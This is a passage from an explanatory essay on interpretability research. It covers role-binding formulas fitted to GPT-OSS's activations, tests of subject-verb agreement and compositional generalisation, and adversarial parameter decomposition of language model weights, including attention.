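The formula is a sum, so one can change part of a sentence by subtracting one binding and adding another. To make *polite* describe the subject instead of the object, McCoy and colleagues subtract the binding of *polite* with the role "adjective of the object" and add its binding with "adjective of the subject". If GPT-OSS uses these bindings, it should treat *The economists stopped the polite tourists* as if it were *The polite economists stopped the tourists*. Across 31 types of edit on the six tasks, it responded as intended 90.3% of the time on average.

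The present-tense task tests subject-verb agreement, because most English verbs change with the number of the subject only in the present tense. *The doctor who praised the bakers called the poet* has to become *The doctor who praises the bakers calls the poet*. A network that relied on the nearest noun would wrongly write *call*, because *bakers* is plural. GPT-OSS gets more than 96% of such conversions right.

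Some of the edits should change a verb's ending. When *The doctors called the baker who praised the poet* is put in the present tense, *praised* becomes *praises*. If the clause moves to the subject, giving *The doctors who praised the poet called the baker*, *praised* becomes *praise* instead. In the present-tense task, edits that moved such a clause from object to subject succeeded 95.8% of the time, compared with 98.0% for edits that moved an adjective and 89.2% for those that moved a prepositional phrase.

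This is good evidence that GPT-OSS uses the structure encoded in its activations to determine the verb's ending. In a further experiment on the passive and present-tense tasks, edits based on sentence structure succeeded, while edits based only on word order mostly failed. For full stops, by contrast, word order explained the vectors better than structure did. A model may well encode word order at the end of a sentence and still use structure when a task requires it.

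McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the vectors of the words they wanted to change, leaving traces of those words in later vectors unchanged. Replacing a word still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. A word's identity seems to be stored mostly in its own vector, while its role is spread over the vectors of many words.

### Who supplies the grammar?

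The formula replaces the activations, but it doesn't contain a complete grammar. In these experiments, a parsing program written by the researchers has to determine that *doctor* is the subject before the formula can bind it to that role. GPT-OSS has to find the subject using its weights, and the method doesn't show how. McCoy and colleagues say they don't explain how networks produce these vectors, and don't claim that networks compute tensor products.

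The fitted formula can also make distinctions that the network doesn't. If a network represented positions only from the left, a formula with positions from both ends would fit it equally well. McCoy and colleagues tested sentences from a small context-free grammar, mostly simple clauses about people in various occupations. We can learn little from a good fit on these sentences about idioms, or about constructions whose roles linguists disagree on.

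McCoy and colleagues tested whether words and roles combine according to a rule. They left certain pairs out when fitting the formula, for instance every list with a C in third position, and then used it on inputs that contained those pairs. If the network stored each pair as an unrelated item, the formula could at best place the affected words at random, which for three words would be right one time in six. For GPT-OSS, when inputs contained several left-out pairs, the formula did substantially better than chance on every task except arithmetic.

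Such systematic representations seem hard to reconcile with the networks of Tosolini and Blevins, which often failed on new verbs. McCoy and colleagues discuss a similar puzzle from a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, in which networks trained on the word *hedgehog* only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. One explanation they consider is that networks develop orderly representations only for combinations that occur in training. Even a lookup table can have orderly entries if training adjusts each one to fit the same pattern. But an entry that training never adjusts won't follow the pattern, and the table contains no rule for filling it in.

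In that case, a formula can accurately describe a network's activations even if the weights contain no corresponding rule. Researchers have to examine the weights to find out whether they contain one.

### Splitting weights into components

Parameter decomposition writes a network's weight matrices as sums of simpler pieces. The simplest kind of piece is a matrix u vᵀ, which takes the dot product of its input with v and multiplies u by the result. Ideally, each piece has one recognisable function, and only a few pieces matter for any given input.

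If each word in the language *the dog sees the dog sees …* has its own axis, a matrix that turns each word into its successor is the sum of three pieces: one turns *the* into *dog*, one turns *dog* into *sees*, and one turns *sees* into *the*. We could also split the matrix into pieces that each read a mixture of all three words, but then every word would need all three pieces. Requiring that few pieces matter at a time favours the first split, in which each piece is one rule of the grammar. If we rotate the axes, the pieces rotate with them and keep their functions.

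*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a version called adversarial parameter decomposition to a language model. Each matrix has an extra term for whatever the pieces leave out, so that the pieces and this term add up to the original weights. The method also tests whether pieces that seem unnecessary for an input really are, by searching for the most damaging combination to remove. Suppose one piece raises the score of a plural verb and another lowers it by the same amount. A test that removes all the supposedly unnecessary pieces together would miss these two, because their effects cancel. The adversarial test would find that removing just one changes the answer.

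Decomposition also makes attention easier to describe. If W_Q is a sum of pieces u_a v_aᵀ and W_K a sum of pieces p_b q_bᵀ, the attention score between positions i and j becomes

s_ij = Σ (v_a · x_i) (u_a · p_b) (q_b · x_j),

where the sum runs over all pairs of pieces. The first factor measures what the current position contains, and the last measures what the earlier position contains. The middle factor is a fixed number that depends only on the weights, and the redundancy between W_Q and W_K doesn't affect it. For subject-verb agreement, one could look for a pair of pieces in which v_a responds where a verb is due, q_b responds to subjects, and u_a · p_b is large. Unlike the table of attention scores for every pair of tokens, this description doesn't grow with the square of the vocabulary.

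*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that the decomposed network behaves much like the original and that pieces of its attention layers have specific, interpretable roles. Most of these pieces span several attention heads. If that holds for other models, researchers who study one head at a time may see only part of a mechanism, as Wen and colleagues warned in their work on brackets. The paper also describes editing the model's weights by hand to change its algorithm, which is a stronger test of the interpretations than labelling each piece.

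Pieces can have an interpretable role in attention without implementing a rule of grammar. Showing that a set of them implements agreement would require removing or editing them and finding that verbs no longer agree with their subjects while the rest of the model's English stays intact. Some test sentences should have another noun between subject and verb, as in *the doctor who praises the bakers calls*, because otherwise a rule that matches the verb to the nearest noun would also pass.
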